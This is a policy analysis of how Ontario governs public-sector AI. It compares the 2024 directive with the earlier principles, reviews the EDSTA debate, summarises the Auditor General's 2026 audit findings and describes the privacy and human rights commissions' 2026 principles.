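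On human rights, Brian Saunderson, another government member, argued that the Human Rights Code already takes priority over other statutes and that section 14 of the bill confirmed this. Section 14 of the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) does give any conflicting act priority over this one, though it does not name the Code. Saunderson was probably right that a human rights clause would have changed little in court. Lindsay was concerned with what happens earlier, when officials are choosing a system and nobody has yet complained.

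Saunderson also cited Charles Finlay, who runs a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, as an expert who thought such a clause unnecessary. Glover remembered Finlay agreeing to it. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario transcript partly supports both. When asked whether the principles should be in the statute, Finlay answered "potentially, yes" for the AI provisions, and later called existing rights law "a sufficient guardrail" for the regulations.

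The opposition's last amendment would have added human rights to the preamble. The chair ruled it out of order, because the committee could change the preamble only if changes elsewhere in the bill made that necessary, and the government had voted those changes down.

The bill became law on 25 November 2024, with its AI sections unchanged since they reached the committee. The preamble to the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) still calls for responsible, transparent, accountable and secure AI "while protecting privacy", and does not mention human rights. Including the principles in the statute might not have helped the applicant much. Under section 13 of EDSTA, a public body's failure to comply with the act does not invalidate its decisions, so the applicant would still have needed some other law to overturn the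 refusal of income support.

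## The binding directive that replaced the principles

Ontario's ministries have had binding rules on AI since 1 December 2024, when the Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect. The beta principles were never binding.

The Directive also replaced the beta on the framework page, where the Government of Ontario now offers the six new principles as a model for other organisations, as it once offered the beta. The government still claims there that Ontario's principles "complement the Canadian federal principles", a phrase it kept from the beta's introduction. The page does not mention the beta or what changed.

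The Directive's text gives 1 December 2024 as its effective date and mentions no later version. One law firm dates an Ontario AI directive to 7 January 2026, but it is unclear whether the firm meant an amendment or a separate document.

### Old and new principles side by side

The two sets match loosely. In the last column, "alpha" marks items that are known only from the earlier draft.

| Beta heading | Closest principle in the Directive | New | Weaker or missing |
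|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent and explainable | Transparent use, with meaningful explanations of decisions | Information for public servants as well as the public | The person asking no longer judges whether an explanation is meaningful |
| Good and fair | Human rights affirming and non-discriminatory | The Charter and the Human Rights Code, by name | Dignity, autonomy and democratic values |
| Safe | Safe, secure and privacy protective; also reliable and valid | Limits on collecting and using personal data | A way to halt a system because its decisions are bad (alpha) |
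| Accountable and responsible | Accountable and responsible | Ongoing human oversight | Regular audits; redress (alpha) |
| Human centric | Benefit to the people of Ontario | People affected by a system, as well as those who use it | An explicit role for human-centred design |
| Sensible and appropriate | Justified and proportionate | A well-defined purpose, with the problem considered before the technology | Environmental side effects (alpha) |

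Several of the additions address complaints reviewers had made about the alpha. The Directive covers both the officials who use a system and the people it affects. Ministries must now ask whether they need AI at all, and deputy ministers and agency heads are responsible for implementing the Directive's principles and requirements.

Safety fared worse in the Directive, where the text under that principle covers only data privacy and security. Reliability has its own principle, under which a system should work "as intended and expected". Unfair software could meet that standard, as it could under the beta. The Directive's definition of validity helps a little by calling for objective evidence that a system meets its requirements. The chief information security officer can stop an activity that poses an imminent security risk, but the Directive gives no official a similar power over a system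 that treats people unfairly.

The principle on explanations is weaker than its heading, which refers to meaningful explanations of decisions. The sentence below it covers only information about how a service or process uses AI, and the binding requirements are no more specific. In the hypothetical fraud-scoring case, the ministry could publish a page stating that it uses software to screen applications and argue that this was enough to comply, even if it never told an applicant why the software gave a score of 82. That would resemble the lender's standard letter under the narrow reading of European data protection law.

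The Directive may also cover fewer systems. It uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system makes inferences from the input it receives. The beta's rule on explanations applied to "automation" of any kind, including a checklist of twenty fixed rules. Whether such a checklist makes inferences is debatable, and the government excludes systems that only follow set rules from its public list of AI uses.

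### What ministries now have to do

The Directive requires risk management in five steps. A ministry that wanted the fraud-scoring software would have to:

1. write down the problem it wants to solve and decide whether using AI is justified;
2. identify the risks, such as false flags against people with disabilities;
3. assess those risks and give the project a risk level;
4. choose controls in proportion to that level, such as a second official's review of every flagged file;
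5. monitor the system, update the assessment and adjust the controls.

The first step might have stopped the purchase, since the ministry would have had to consider whether it needed AI at all to find fraud. But unlike the federal directive, Ontario's Directive does not define the risk levels or list the controls for each.

Ontario's ministry responsible for digital services fills some of these gaps with a playbook, which explains how to meet each requirement, and a workbook, which other ministries complete for every proposed project. An executive committee reviews the workbook and endorses the project, and a council of technology executives approves it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes this process and reports that the ministry had not yet decided who would track projects after endorsement, or on what timetable.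 The fifth step was therefore the least developed, though it is the most likely to reveal a run of bad flags.

Ministries must also give the digital ministry an annual report on their AI uses and the risks, and the cabinet committee receives a combined report. Provincial agencies report to the ministry that oversees them. A ministry or agency must disclose when AI is involved in a decision that directly affects someone, or when people interact with AI themselves, as with a chatbot. It must also give the public a way to ask about that use.

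A ministry can get an exemption only in exceptional circumstances, with a business case and the approval of Management Board of Cabinet. The Directive is slightly inconsistent about who approves exemptions, because its list of roles also lets the committee's secretary, a senior official, approve them. For systems that ministries were using before December 2024, the Directive leaves the details to later guidance. The Directive sets no penalty for skipping a step. Officials must review it at least every two years, so the first review is due around December 2026.

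### A published list with three entries

The list of AI uses that the Directive requires does exist. The Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service* has data files dated 1 December 2025, exactly a year after the Directive took effect. By August 2026 the Government of Ontario had listed three tools, all for its own staff:

- a general assistant that writes and summarises text, launched in May 2024;
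- REGi, launched in June 2025, which finds and counts the requirements in nearly 3,500 statutes and regulations;
- a chatbot, launched in December 2025, that answers policy questions for more than 10,000 social assistance staff.

The chatbot matters most to the public. A caseworker deciding on an application for income support might ask it about the rules, and a wrong answer could lead to a wrong refusal. It is unclear whether the government counts this as AI involvement in a decision about a member of the public. If so, it would have to tell applicants.

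The list has three tools, which is few for a public service of about 55,000 people and fewer than the eight in the old voluntary catalogue. It may still include everything within its scope, which excludes agencies, systems still in planning, and uses that officials consider too sensitive for legal, security or commercial reasons, among others. But readers cannot see how many uses officials withheld for those reasons. Each entry describes the tool, its data and the human's part in using it, but gives no risk level or test results, so readers cannot tell from the list whether the tool works.

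### From challenging decisions to learning about them

The alpha principles called for a process of redress. When the Government of Ontario introduced the beta principles, its web page guaranteed processes "to challenge decisions made with the use of AI". The current page promises processes "to learn more about decisions made with the use of AI". The rest of the promise has hardly changed, so the change from "challenge" to "learn more about" was probably deliberate. It removes the promised means of challenging decisions, which people had asked for in the 2021 consultation.

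The Directive is consistent with the newer promise. The channel for questions about AI "does not create a new avenue for seeking review of decisions", and people keep any appeal rights they already have by law. The accountability principle adds a process for raising concerns, but the Directive does not require a ministry to reopen a decision because of a concern.

There is a reasonable case for relying on ordinary appeals instead of creating a separate one for AI errors. An ordinary appeal covers the whole decision, whether the mistake came from the software, the official or the application form, and a separate one might leave people unsure where to go. An applicant who was refused income support, for example, could use any appeal that the law on that benefit provides.

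Appeals would help other applicants less. An honest applicant whose payment arrives a month late after a fraud review has no refusal to appeal. An appeal body hearing one person's case may never learn about the hundreds of honest people the software flagged that year. Even the refused applicant would struggle to prepare a good appeal, because the Directive gives no clear right to see the score or the factors behind it.

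### What the Auditor General found

The Auditor General's report, dated 12 May 2026, covers January to November 2025, so it shows the Directive in its first year. The auditors interviewed officials, tested selected AI projects against the Directive and compared the province's AI strategy with those of other governments.

By August 2025, only 1,800 of 55,000 staff (3%) had completed the government's voluntary course on responsible AI use, which had been available since January 2024. The Directive makes deputy ministers responsible for ensuring that everyone it covers knows their duties. Some staff may have learned about the rules in other ways, but the course cannot do much to meet that requirement when so few have taken it.

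Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 staff visited some 400 AI websites. About 60% of the sites (244) scored five or less out of ten on a Microsoft security tool, and the auditors classed them as unsafe. That is a share of websites, not visits, so staff may have spent little time on the worst ones. The ministry had no controls to monitor what staff uploaded, so it could not rule out leaks of personal information, though these figures don't show that any occurred.

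The government had approved only one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, which accounted for about 6% of staff use of such sites. But Global News reported that, according to internal government presentations, more than 15,000 staff used Copilot every week, the highest use in Canada. Both could be true, since a tool can have many users and still account for a small share of use. Global News also reported that the government bans staff from using other chatbots in most cases, but the auditors found that staff could still open them.

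The Document Verification Service was the most direct test of the principles. It uses facial recognition to check people's identity online before they use government services, and the province expects it to cover social assistance eventually. The supplier had tested it on 214 people, a group that the supplier's own 2022 report called "too small" and that did not reflect Canada's population. A 2023 test of whether the system could detect fake faces included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

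A small sample can easily hide bias. If 11 of the 214 people belonged to one ethnic group, and the system wrongly rejected 5% of people in that group, the test would still find no errors among those 11 more than half the time. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, the ministry did not challenge the supplier's reports and had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch. The ministry had also bought a proprietary product that did not show how it reached its decisions, which would make it hard to give a rejected person a meaningful explanation.

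The auditors treated representative test data as a requirement of the Directive. The published Directive has no such rule, so they probably took it from the supporting guidance. The Directive's principles on discrimination and validity support using representative data, but a ministry that read only the Directive could miss the requirement.

The audit also covered AI scribes, which turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into medical notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers that doctors could buy from. In its tests, notes from 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Accuracy counted for 4% of a supplier's score and controls against bias for 2%, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A supplier could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. Using a scribe was optional and doctors were advised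 to check the notes, but that scoring is hard to reconcile with a principle that AI should be reliable and valid.

The digital ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it. It reported that it had since blocked high-risk AI websites and that about 23,000 staff now used Copilot Chat each month. It was still working out how to train everyone. For the identity service, it described a phased launch, testing with diverse users, and alternatives such as in-person verification. In-person checks would keep a wrongly rejected applicant from losing access altogether, but the ministry gave no error rates for different groups. The auditors had not verified any of these changes and planned to check them in a follow-up after two years. Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, bias, and security more weight in future purchases, but agreed to set minimum scores.

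### A statute still waiting for its AI rules

The Directive does not cover hospitals, universities, school boards or cities. EDSTA could cover them, and the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought its AI sections into force on 29 January 2025. But those sections still depend on regulations, and the government does not appear to have made any on AI as of late 2026. Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) noted the lack of AI regulations in March.

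In April, Christopher Parsons, a research director at the privacy commissioner's office, called the act "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*). Teresa Scassa, a law professor who chairs the government's expert group on AI, made a similar but milder criticism in *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, where she saw "no obvious movement" on drafting the AI regulations.

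In *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, the Government of Ontario promises more consultation on possible requirements for the broader public sector. On 30 November 2026, the province released an industrial strategy for AI, with targets for jobs, investment and data centres. According to a policy institute's assessment, the Canadian Shield Institute's *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026), the strategy relies on frameworks for public trust, some of which are still to come, and does not commit the province to legislating on AI.

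### What the two commissions added

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published their own guidance, *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 21 January 2026 for ministries and the broader public sector. The guidance is not binding, but it restores several things that the Directive weakened or left out.

| Subject | 2024 Directive | January 2026 principles |
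|---|---|---|
| Testing | Systems should work as intended | Systems should meet independent standards, in the conditions where people will use them |
| Safety | Mainly data privacy and security | Also health, economic security and the environment; institutions should switch off unsafe systems |
| Explanations | How a service or process uses AI | How and why a system produced its output |
| Human decision-maker | No right to choose one | People can opt out of high-risk automated decisions and ask for a review of others |
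| Challenges | Existing appeals only | Affected groups can challenge the design and its results, and seek recourse |
| Enforcement | Inside government | An independent body with power to order changes |

The principles also call for traceability, which was missing from Ontario's alpha.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission also sent the head of the public service a letter comparing their principles with the Directive. *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* diplomatically presents the two sets as complementary, but warns that without the extra detail in the two bodies' principles, institutions may mistake treating everyone the same for treating them equally. Fraud software that applied one threshold to everyone could still treat disabled people unequally if it misread signs of disability.

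These principles are likely to carry more weight than the beta did, because the bodies that wrote them also oversee privacy and human rights law. The two bodies plan to use the principles when they assess how organisations adopt AI, and Scassa expects both to receive complaints about it. According to Urosevic, the privacy commissioner has already applied similar expectations in a decision on McMaster University's use of exam-monitoring software. The two bodies also recommend an independent regulator with the power to enforce all the principles and a general right to a human decision-maker, but both would need legislation.
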